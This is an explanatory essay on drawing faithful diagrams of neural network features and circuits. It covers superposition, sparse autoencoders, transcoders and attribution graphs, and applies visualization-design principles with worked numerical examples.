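# Designing faithful pictures of neural network features and circuits

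## What is being drawn: neurons, features, weights and circuits

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are set by training rather than by a programmer. The people who build a network choose how it learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up with, and mostly they cannot read those rules directly from the numbers afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the rules, and it presents much of its evidence as pictures. Some pictures use an image, or text snippets with certain words highlighted, to show what one part of a network responds to. Others are diagrams, with boxes for parts of the network and arrows for the effect of one part on another.

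A picture of a neural network is faithful when every box, arrow, colour, position and label that carries meaning corresponds to something the network does. But a network does not come divided into labelled parts, and the units that are easiest to draw are often the wrong ones.

### What one neuron computes

A neuron takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the input.

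Take an invented neuron that detects cars. It has three inputs: a window detector with weight +1.0, a wheel detector with weight +1.5 and a dog-fur detector with weight −2.0. The bias is −0.5. On a photograph of a parked car, the three detectors have activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so the sum is

(1.0 × 2.0) + (1.5 × 1.0) + (−2.0 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 2.0

and the car neuron's activation is 2.0. Now put a dog in the driver's seat, so that the fur detector rises to 3.0. The sum drops to −3.0, ReLU turns it into zero, and the car neuron is silent.

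Figures of networks show four different quantities, and this small case contains all of them.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Parked car (window, wheel, fur) | Dog in the car (window, wheel, fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | How strongly does this unit fire on this input? | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 |
| Weight | How strongly does one unit connect to another, whatever the input? | +1.0, +1.5, −2.0 | +1.0, +1.5, −2.0 |
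| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this unit's activation rose a little? | +1.0, +1.5, −2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attribution (here, activation × gradient) | How much did this unit contribute to this output? | +2.0, +1.5, −1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the parked car's three connections are drawn as arrows whose thickness represents weight, fur gets the thickest arrow. If thickness represents attribution instead, windows get the thickest arrow and fur the thinnest. Both drawings are correct, but a reader who does not know which quantity the thickness represents will misread at least one of them.

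The zero attribution for fur in the last column can be misleading. Fur silences the neuron, and without it the activation would be 3.0. The gradient and the attribution are both zero because a *small* change in fur makes no difference when the sum is as low as −3.0. Other attribution methods would give fur a nonzero value, so a figure that shows attributions needs to be labeled with the method used.

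### Layers, channels and the residual stream

Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Many of the early circuit diagrams depict InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture the activations of one layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detector. A channel is one detector across all positions.

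Vision papers often write "neuron" when they mean a whole channel. This matters for drawing because the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the grid is 5 × 5, a single arrow between two boxes represents 25 weights.

Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back:

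new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes what proportion of information to draw from each position in the text, then adds the weighted mix to the stream. These proportions make up the head's attention pattern. People often call them attention weights, but they belong with the activations because the head computes them anew for each input. Some heads, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If the text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head at the second B draws on the position just after the first B and raises the model's score for C.

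Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting values and everything that earlier components added. A diagram can therefore have an arrow directly from a component in layer 2 to one in layer 20.

### The claim that circuits can be read

The modern circuit diagram rests on three claims that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made in *Zoom In* and labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper defines a feature as a number that depends on the input, usually the activation of a neuron or of a weighted combination of neurons. A meaningful feature responds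 to a property that a person can put into words, such as a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

Their best case is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each channel in the family responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the channels cover the full circle. The weights that feed them can be interpreted by eye. The positive weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation lie along a curve in the grid, so the later unit fires when pieces of a curve line up in the right places. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve. When the team set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern, the handmade circuit behaved much like the learned one.

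That is good evidence for curves but weaker evidence about networks in general, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged its gaps. They could not rule out that rare inputs of some other kind also make the detectors fire. Many smaller weights had no known role. For the third claim, their only evidence was anecdotal, a couple of simple features that recurred across several vision models. Their standard for understanding a circuit is being able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, which makes the programme testable.

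### Why a neuron is often the wrong unit

Channel 55 of "mixed4e", a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No shared property explains this. Images that researchers optimise to excite the channel contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and it quickly makes a diagram hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single arrow between them stands for 25 possible connections.

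One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers named this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, and the features overlap.

A toy case shows how two neurons can represent three features. The neurons are the two axes of a flat sheet, and the features are arrows on it, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the current activation extends along its arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. The scheme therefore works when features rarely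 occur together, as with cars and dogs. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap also creates connections between features, called interference weights, that have no useful role in the network's behaviour.

On this view a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. This view is hard to avoid for the residual stream, because nothing in the design of a transformer singles out its individual coordinates. In practice some coordinates do stand out, and a March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads,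 like neurons, are polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse to serve as units.

Still, neurons are not arbitrary directions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) found that random directions in a vision model often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. Superposition also remains a hypothesis about large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own. It also lists representations that no single direction captures. Treating each feature as a direction is therefore a working assumption, and a figure that draws features as boxes relies on it.

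### Three tools for finding features

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes the list of activations at one place in the model, converts it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. Each entry of the long list is a candidate feature with its own direction. In the standard version, training minimises

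‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list, z the long one, D the table of feature directions, and λ the price of having features active. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to find, and the result depends on how researchers set it up. A larger one may replace one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and Barez and colleagues report that training runs which differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

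A **transcoder** has the same long, mostly empty list in the middle as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so its features describe what is present at one place in the network but not how it got there. A transcoder can stand in for the block, so its features also describe steps in the computation. This makes connections between features much easier to calculate, because the calculation no longer has to go through the block's polysemantic neurons.

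A **cross-layer transcoder** lets each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. With ordinary transcoders, information that persists through ten layers can appear as ten near-identical boxes; a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. Replacing every MLP in a model with such transcoders produces a replacement model. Attribution graphs (diagrams of how features produced one output on one prompt) describe this replacement model rather than the original. Barez and colleagues report that the replacement for an 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can force an exact match on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and adding back whatever the transcoder missed. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that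 the features shown are the original model's own steps.

### Two things called "feature visualization"

The term "feature visualization" is confusing because it has two current meanings. In *Feature Visualization* and the vision work after it, the term means a synthetic image. Researchers start from random noise, calculate how changing each pixel would make a chosen neuron or direction fire more strongly, adjust the image, and repeat. In some papers on language models, the term means a display of real text on which a feature is active, often with the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. *Feature Visualization* mentioned in 2017 that some earlier authors had also used the term for attribution.

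Everything in the synthetic image raised the activation, so the image is evidence about what causes the feature to activate, though it may not resemble anything the network receives in use. Dataset examples show what activates the feature in practice, at both weak and strong levels, but a photograph contains many things besides the one that activated the feature. From here on, "optimised image" means the synthetic kind and "example panel" means the display of dataset examples.

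Either can serve as a label inside a diagram. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and optimised images to the variable names an engineer makes up while reverse engineering it. A program runs just as well when its variables have the wrong names, so readers of a diagram have reason to worry that its labels may be wrong.

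### From optimised images to attribution graphs

Attempts to picture what networks learn predate these terms, but the present line of work took shape in the online journal *Distill*, which published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017 and the circuit studies of vision models between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the same researchers then turned to language models. Anthropic published a mathematical account of transformer circuits in December 2021 and a study of superposition in toy models in September 2022, and in October 2023 it used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024 researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters. Cross-layer transcoders, attribution graphs and open-source tools followed in 2025, and the website Neuronpedia offers outsiders ready-made features for several open models. As of 2026,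 Barez and colleagues count only a handful of applications of cross-layer transcoders, which they attribute to the computing time needed to train them (about 3,844 GPU-hours for one 9-billion-parameter model) and the complexity of using them. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to trace and even harder to draw.

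## Deciding what each mark means

In the car neuron example, an arrow's thickness could represent a weight or an attribution, and the two drawings ranked the inputs differently. Every box, arrow, colour, size, position, image or label that carries meaning (a "mark" from here on) requires a similar choice. Researchers who study charts and software diagrams developed criteria for these choices well before anyone drew a circuit from a language model, and their criteria apply here with little change.

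### All the facts and only the facts

The first criterion comes from a program that designed charts automatically. *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) treats a chart as a sentence in a graphical language. A language can express a given list of facts if it has a sentence that encodes every fact on the list and no others. Encoding extra facts is a problem because they may be false. In Mackinlay's example, each car in a database gets a bar whose length stands for the country that made the car. Countries have no order, but the longer bars make American cars look longer or better than the rest. A grid with cars along one side, countries along the other and a dot for each match avoids the problem.

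False facts get into circuit diagrams just as easily. Suppose a figure shows three attention heads as boxes, and the drawing software stretches each box to fit its label. Some readers will assume the head with the widest box is the most important, when it only has the longest label. Boxes of equal width would fix this.

Mackinlay proved that position on an axis cannot express a relation in which one item has several values, since one mark cannot be in two places. A cross-layer transcoder feature has such a relation to layers, because it reads from one and writes to many. If height represents the layer, a single box can show where the feature reads but not everywhere it writes. Drawing the box several times could show every layer, but readers would normally take the boxes for separate features. It is usually better to keep one box and say that its height shows the layer the feature reads from.

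Several designs may pass this test, and Mackinlay would pick the one that people read most accurately. He relied on experiments by the statisticians Cleveland and McGill, in which people judged positions on a common scale better than lengths, and lengths better than areas or colour saturation. Colour shows amounts poorly but separates categories very well. Mackinlay's rule is to give the most important information the mark that people read most accurately. Circuit diagrams tend to break this rule because they use position for layers and tokens, and thickness or colour for the size of each contribution. If an argument depends on one path contributing 40% and another 30%, the author should print those numbers on the arrows.

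### Changes in the data and changes in the picture

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, test a figure by asking what would happen to it if the data were different. They separate the thing under study from the way a computer stores it, and both of these from the picture. One equation connects them:

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

The symbols read from right to left. α is a change in the data, r₁ and r₂ are two ways of storing data, v is the drawing procedure, and ω is the change a viewer sees in the picture. Changing the data and then drawing it must give the same result as drawing it first and then changing the picture. For any α there is an ω that solves the equation, so it is more useful to ask whether α and ω are a sensible match. The paper derives three principles from this.

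Representation invariance covers the case in which α does nothing. If the data are the same, the picture should be the same, however the computer stores them. A change in storage that makes the same data look different is called a "hallucinator". Neuron numbering is a common source of hallucinators, because the order of the numbers makes no difference to the network.

Unambiguous data depiction is the converse principle that if two pictures are the same, the data should be too. A change in the data that doesn't change the picture is called a "confuser". For example, if an arrow's thickness represents the absolute size of a weight and all arrows are black, weights of +2 and −2 look identical, although one excites the next neuron and the other inhibits it.

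Visual-data correspondence means that an important change in the data should produce a noticeable visual change of a matching kind. If the visual change is a mess, the figure has a "jumbler". If an obvious visual change represents a trivial change in the data, the figure has a "misleader". A diagram with boxes of equal size has a misleader, because deleting a feature that contributes 1% to the output leaves as big a gap as deleting one that contributes 60%.

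The third principle also helps in choosing colours. A diverging scale makes zero neutral and gives positive and negative numbers opposite hues, so reversing the sign of every weight swaps every colour for its opposite. On a scale that runs from dark blue through green to yellow, the same reversal changes the colours in a way that has no obvious interpretation. Weights suit a diverging scale because they have a sign and a natural zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a single hue that gets darker is enough.

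A confuser can be hard to spot in an otherwise careful figure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes an attribution graph for a prompt in which a language model had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt already supplied the N, and the model added DAG. The main paths in the graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and the graph shows almost no influence from "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which their method holds fixed and does not explain. The graph could therefore look the same whether the model ignored "National" or used it to direct attention, and a reader could easily conclude that the model barely uses the word.

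Kindlmann and Scheidegger consider some confusers acceptable. For instance, some diagrams of fluid flow deliberately leave out speed because they are meant to show the pattern of directions. It can also be reasonable to leave out the causes of attention patterns, as long as the reader knows they are missing.

### One symbol for each meaning

*The “Physics” of Notations* (Moody, 2009), a paper on software engineering diagrams, calls for a one-to-one match between symbols and the concepts they represent. There are four ways to break this rule, and circuit diagrams are prone to all of them.

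Moody considers overload, where one symbol has several meanings, the worst problem because it makes a diagram ambiguous. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Visual Representations in Requirements Engineering*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevicius (2009) found an extreme case in i*, a notation for the goals of the people involved in a software project. It has 27 types of relationship but only five visually distinct links, so readers have to tell most of the relationships apart by their labels. In circuit diagrams, the arrow is the most overloaded symbol. It can represent a fixed weight, a contribution on one prompt, or an attention head moving information between tokens, sometimes all in the same figure. A frame around several boxes is nearly as overloaded, since it could mean that they share a layer, that they belong to one attention head, or that the author thought them similar. Giving each meaning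 its own line style or shape solves the problem, and labels can then be used to identify individual parts.

Redundancy means using several symbols for one meaning. If inhibition is a red arrow in one panel and a line with a blunt end in the next, readers will look for a difference that does not exist. One consistent symbol can still combine two cues, as when every inhibitory arrow is both red and blunt. Moody recommends this double coding because it makes symbols easier to tell apart, and here it also helps readers who cannot distinguish red from green.

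Excess means a symbol that stands for nothing. Moody's example is the comment box in UML, the standard language for software diagrams. The box looks like part of the system but only holds a remark. A circuit diagram with a box reading "acronym is assembled here" has the same flaw, and plain text beside the diagram would be better.

The last violation, deficit, occurs when a concept has no symbol. Moody considers it desirable in most cases, because most software systems are too complicated to draw in full. Mackinlay wanted all the facts shown, but his program worked from a list of requested facts, and a user could tell it to leave some details out. The two therefore agree once the author has decided what the figure is meant to show.

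Diagrams of neural networks call for more caution than diagrams of software. An engineer who notices a gap in a software diagram can look up the missing part in the code. In a picture of a trained network, the author may not know what the missing part does, and it may account for most of the behaviour. Omissions therefore belong in the legend, with a number where possible. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with their default settings typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

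### The invariance test with numbers

A ReLU neuron with one input x, an input weight of 2, an output weight of 3 and no bias passes on 3 × ReLU(2x). If the weights are changed to 20 and 0.3, it passes on 0.3 × ReLU(20x), which is the same for every x because the activation is ten times as large and the output weight ten times as small. (A bias would also have to grow tenfold.) For x = 1, the quantities that a figure might show are as follows.

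| Quantity | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 20 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 2 | 20 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Activation of the neuron | 2 | 20 |
| Incoming arrow as activation × weight | 2 | 20 |
| Outgoing arrow as activation × weight | 6 | 6 |
| Incoming arrow as a share of all inputs | 1 | 1 |

If thickness represents the raw weight, the outgoing arrow is thicker in the first drawing, but in the second the incoming arrow is about 67 times as thick as the outgoing one, even though both drawings show the same function. Hiding every weight below 1 makes this worse, because the first drawing keeps both arrows while the second loses the outgoing one, so the neuron appears to have no output.

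Multiplying each weight by the activation at the arrow's source keeps the outgoing arrow at 6. The incoming arrow still goes from 2 to 20, because its size depends on the neuron's own arbitrary scale. Dividing each incoming contribution by the total for that neuron's inputs fixes this, and the resulting shares sum to 1. A single input always has a share of 1. With a second input whose weight and activation are both 1, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and they stay the same after rescaling, when the contributions are 20 and 10. If some contributions are negative, the total should be the sum of their absolute values. Otherwise, contributions of +2 and −1.9 would get shares of 20 and −19.

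The 6 on the outgoing arrow can also change if that arrow ends at another hidden neuron, because rescaling that neuron changes the weights on its incoming arrows. Only arrows into the network's final output have a fixed unit, so every hidden node needs its inputs normalised.

Normalising hides the absolute size of a neuron's inputs, so a neuron with inputs of 0.02 and 0.01 looks just like one with inputs of 2 and 1. The author can prevent this confusion by printing each node's effect on the final output inside its box.

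The same freedom exists in transcoders. The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use multiplies a feature's activation by the length of the vector that the feature writes. Doubling the activation and halving the vector therefore costs nothing, provided that the feature's threshold doubles too. It follows that an activation of 12 for one feature and 6 for another does not mean that the first is twice as strongly present. Comparing each feature with its own maximum on a stated dataset is safer. (Many language models use smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. Those do not scale in exactly this way, so the rescaling test does not strictly apply to their individual neurons.)

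A second test is to reorder the neurons and their inputs. Suppose that four neurons each have two inputs from the layer below, which also has four neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 receive from inputs 1 and 3, and neurons 2 and 4 from inputs 2 and 4. A heat map of the weights is then a checkerboard. If the neurons and the inputs are both listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the map becomes two solid blocks, which look like two separate modules even though the connections are the same. The author should base the order on the data and state the reason for it. For instance, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 have a natural order because each responds most strongly to curves of a particular orientation.

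Rotation is the corresponding test for the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and one component writes (3, 4) while a later component reads along the direction (1, 0). The effect of the first on the second is (3 × 1) + (4 × 0) = 3. Turning every direction by 90 degrees makes the first component write (−4, 3) and the second read along (0, 1), so the effect is still 3. The turn changes a bar chart of the coordinates but not an arrow that represents the effect. A figure about what the model computes should therefore show effects between components, though a figure about the coordinates that stand out in practice has good reason to show them individually.

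The outcome of an invariance test depends on what the figure is about. If it shows how training changed the raw weights, those weights are the data, and line thickness should represent them.

### Position

Variation in a mark affects readers even if the author gave it no meaning. Moody notes that size, colour and location have no formal meaning in UML class diagrams, but readers interpret them anyway and find it hard to stop. Location is the easiest of these to leave undefined, because an author can make every box grey and the same size but must still put each one in a different place.

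In diagrams of language models, height can represent the layer and horizontal position the token. Information in an ordinary left-to-right language model never travels to an earlier layer or an earlier token, so no arrow should point down or to the left. If one does, the figure contains an error or height means something else. Mackinlay gives a similar example, a chart of university courses in which links represent prerequisites and height represents the timetable. The chart makes it easy to see that an advanced database course is scheduled before its own prerequisite.

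Even in this layout, only part of a feature's position has a meaning. Ten features in the same layer at the same token cannot all be drawn at one point, so the author has to spread them out. Chart designers call such meaningless displacement jitter. The author can state in the legend that the spread has no meaning, or give it one by sorting the features by contribution. A box that stands for a group of features from different layers has no single correct vertical position, so its placement is at best an approximation.

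In many schematics, position represents nothing. Software often places the boxes with a force-directed layout, which treats arrows as springs and lets the boxes settle. Kindlmann and Scheidegger added a few shortcuts to a small graph, which were arrows between nodes that longer paths already connected. The order of the nodes stayed the same, but the force-directed layout rearranged the whole picture, while a layout that showed order by height hardly changed. The same problem will arise when someone draws a circuit before and after switching off one feature, so it is best to lay out the first graph and keep every box in place for the second.

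### Distances on projected maps

Maps of activations are harder to read than diagrams because they convey information mainly through position. A layer with hundreds of neurons turns each input into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP place these points on a flat page and are designed to keep close neighbours together. For example, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* collected activations from a million images, arranged them with UMAP, laid a grid over the result, and drew an optimised image for the average activation in each cell. UMAP preserves some of the local structure of the original space, so neighbouring cells often represent similar activations. But two cells ten centimetres apart are not necessarily twice as different as two cells five centimetres apart.

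Moving the grid by half a cell changes which activations go into each average, and therefore changes the images. If two unrelated groups land in the same cell, their average may resemble neither. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* makes the size of a cell depend on how many activations it averages, so readers can at least distinguish a crowded region from one that rests on a few points.

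In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) give the clearest evidence that such maps can mislead. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded its ten output probabilities after each pass through the training data (an epoch). The network suddenly learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21. The change was hard to find on t-SNE and UMAP maps of these epochs because all the points moved, not just the 1s. Both methods position each point based on the entire dataset, and both are sensitive to their starting conditions. The network was nearly stable from about epoch 30, but the maps kept changing from one epoch to the next until training ended at epoch 99.

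A second test used a clothing-image classifier that confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The t-SNE map wrongly showed them as separate clusters. UMAP grouped them together but could not show whether the network confused all three at once or only two at a time.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger prefer linear projections, in which a point's place on the page is a weighted sum of its coordinates. The weights stay the same when the data change, so a point moves only if its own activations do. In the clothing example, each class has a fixed spot on the page, and a picture's position is the average of these spots, weighted by the network's probabilities. A picture that the network rates 50% sandal and 50% sneaker is halfway between those two spots, and one split evenly among three classes is in the middle of the triangle they form. Most of the footwear lay along the edges of its triangle, so the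 network mainly confused two classes at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the interior of theirs, so the network confused all three.

Linear projections also have confusers, meaning different data that look the same when drawn. If ten classes are spaced evenly around a circle, an input image split evenly between two opposite classes lands in the centre, and so does one for which the network gives all ten classes equal probability. The Grand Tour, an older technique, slowly rotates the data so that points that coincide in one view separate in another. A printed page can't show this rotation, so its author has to pick the view that suits the argument.

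The views of two layers need to be aligned, as well as linear, before they can be compared. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger give the example of a layer that reverses the sign of both coordinates, which is a half-turn. If an animation moves each point in a straight line to its new place, all the points meet at the origin halfway through, and a simple rotation looks like a collapse of the data.

The examples in this study were small classifiers with ten outputs, each with a clear meaning. Hidden layers have no such ready-made axes, and nonlinear maps remain useful for finding groups that nobody thought to look for. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) uses t-SNE plots of successive layers alongside linear projections designed to separate particular classes. Li and Scheidegger, who also worked on the Grand Tour, later returned to UMAP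 in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021), which aligns the maps of different layers so that readers can compare them. A sensible routine is to explore with a nonlinear map, redraw it from several random starting points, and then confirm any pattern in a linear projection or in the original distances.

### A model legend

A legend should state what quantity each mark represents, its unit, the data behind it and what the author left out. A legend for an attribution graph of the acronym prompt could look like this.

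| Mark | Quantity | Unit | Data | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One active feature, or a group with its size printed in the corner | Number of features | This prompt | Inactive features; features removed by pruning, with their number |
| Height of a box | Layer the feature reads from (for a group, the average) | Layer number | Structure of the transcoder | Layers the feature writes to |
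| Column | Token at which the feature is active | Token position | This prompt | Nothing; the spread within a column has no meaning |
| Arrow thickness | Contribution to the target, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all its inputs | Share from 0 to 1 | This prompt, with attention patterns fixed | Effects through attention patterns; shares below 0.02 |
| Arrow colour and tip | Blue and pointed if positive, red and blunt if negative | Sign | Same as thickness | Nothing |
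| Dashed box | Error node, the part of an activation that the transcoder missed | None | This prompt | The causes of the error, since error nodes have no inputs |
| Label | The author's description of the feature | Words | Strongest examples in a named dataset | Weaker examples |

The entry for thickness has to define it as a share of all inputs, including the ones the author removed. If a feature has inputs of 6 and 2 and twenty more of 0.1 each, the total is 10, and the two large arrows have shares of 60% and 20%. If the author removes the small inputs before calculating the shares, they become 75% and 25%, and the figure appears to account for all of the feature's input.

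The data column also shows that marks in the same figure can rest on different evidence. In this graph, the arrows come from one prompt, while the labels come from other texts in which the same features were active. A label that fits those texts well may therefore be wrong for the prompt in the figure.

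## Choosing what a node stands for

A box in a circuit diagram usually stands for a feature, but it could also stand for a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a piece of the network's weights. The choice limits what the diagram can show, because anything that happens inside a box is invisible.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal set of units for dividing up a network as unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They are not sure that such a set exists. For now, authors have to pick the unit that suits their claim and know how that unit tends to fail.

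### Layers, heads and neurons

Layers, heads and neurons are already part of the architecture, so nobody has to train a second network to find them. Anyone who looks up head 7 in layer 12 of the same model will find the same head. These units suit claims about location, such as the layer at which information moves from one word to another.

However, these parts are often polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 channel for cats and cars. One task can also be split across several parts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Three attention heads in one layer estimate how many characters still fit. The first head's output is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters and the third's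 between 5 and 15, so the sum of the three outputs can be used to distinguish all these values. A diagram with a single box for the first head, labelled "characters remaining", would wrongly imply that this head makes the estimate alone. It would be better to put all three heads in a frame with that label and print in each head's box the range over which its output varies most.

Neurons are smaller units, but they make poor circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features in three image models. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, feature circuits accounted for 82% to 94% of a model's score for a given class, and neuron circuits accounted for 32% to 61%. Some of the difference comes from how the important nodes are picked. With a simpler method, neuron circuits in one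 model did no better than random neurons (23% against 25%), while feature circuits still reached 65%.

Neurons are a workable fallback when nobody has trained a sparse autoencoder or transcoder for the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret when they fire strongly, so they ignored weak activations when they used neurons as nodes. Even then, transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure of feature quality they tried.

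### Directions and dictionary features

A node can also be a direction that a researcher finds by looking for a specific concept. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights define a direction in the activations. This works well for a known concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual sparse autoencoder features could identify a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. None of the autoencoders they tested did as well as the linear probes.

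A probe can only detect what researchers choose to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without looking at features and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns a list of features, called its dictionary, without needing a concept chosen in advance. Dictionary features are now the usual nodes in diagrams of language models, so most of the problems below concern them.

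### Components of the weights

Directions and dictionary features describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is to find simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. Setting the others to zero should leave the output almost unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weights are the matrix [2 1; 1 2], where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose also that the only inputs it ever receives are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights can then be split as follows:

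[2 1; 1 2] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

For the input (1, 1), the first component outputs (3, 3) and the second outputs (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (1, −1). A diagram of the neurons would need four arrows for either input, while a diagram of the components needs one box for each kind of input.

This approach is attractive because the components are parts of the original network rather than a substitute for it, and because one component can include weights from several heads or layers. In principle, the three heads that estimate the remaining characters could share a box.

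However, there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum. The matrix above is also [2 0; 0 2] + [0 1; 1 0], and both of those components matter for every input. The preferred split also depends on the data. If the layer sometimes received (1, 0), both components of the first split would be active. The author therefore has to state which data the decomposition used and how small an effect had to be before a component counted as inactive. The components also have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one does from the inputs on which it matters.

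### One concept, many features

A box labelled "say 'during'" in an attribution graph may not appear every time the model is about to write that word, though readers will expect it to. Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew.

This is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that category.

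Splitting makes it hard to compare diagrams. If the "during" box from one prompt is missing from the next prompt's diagram, the model may be using a different mechanism, or the dictionary may represent the second context with a different feature. Authors often address this by merging related features into a supernode. They should at least test the label on other prompts and print the result, such as "active on 5 of 12".

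A larger dictionary can also combine concepts that the model keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for any picture. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one of these is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty is lower, although the nine features carry no more information than the six. In a diagram made with the larger dictionary, a later step that depends only on colour would get its input from a "blue square" box, and readers might wrongly conclude that the step also depends on shape.

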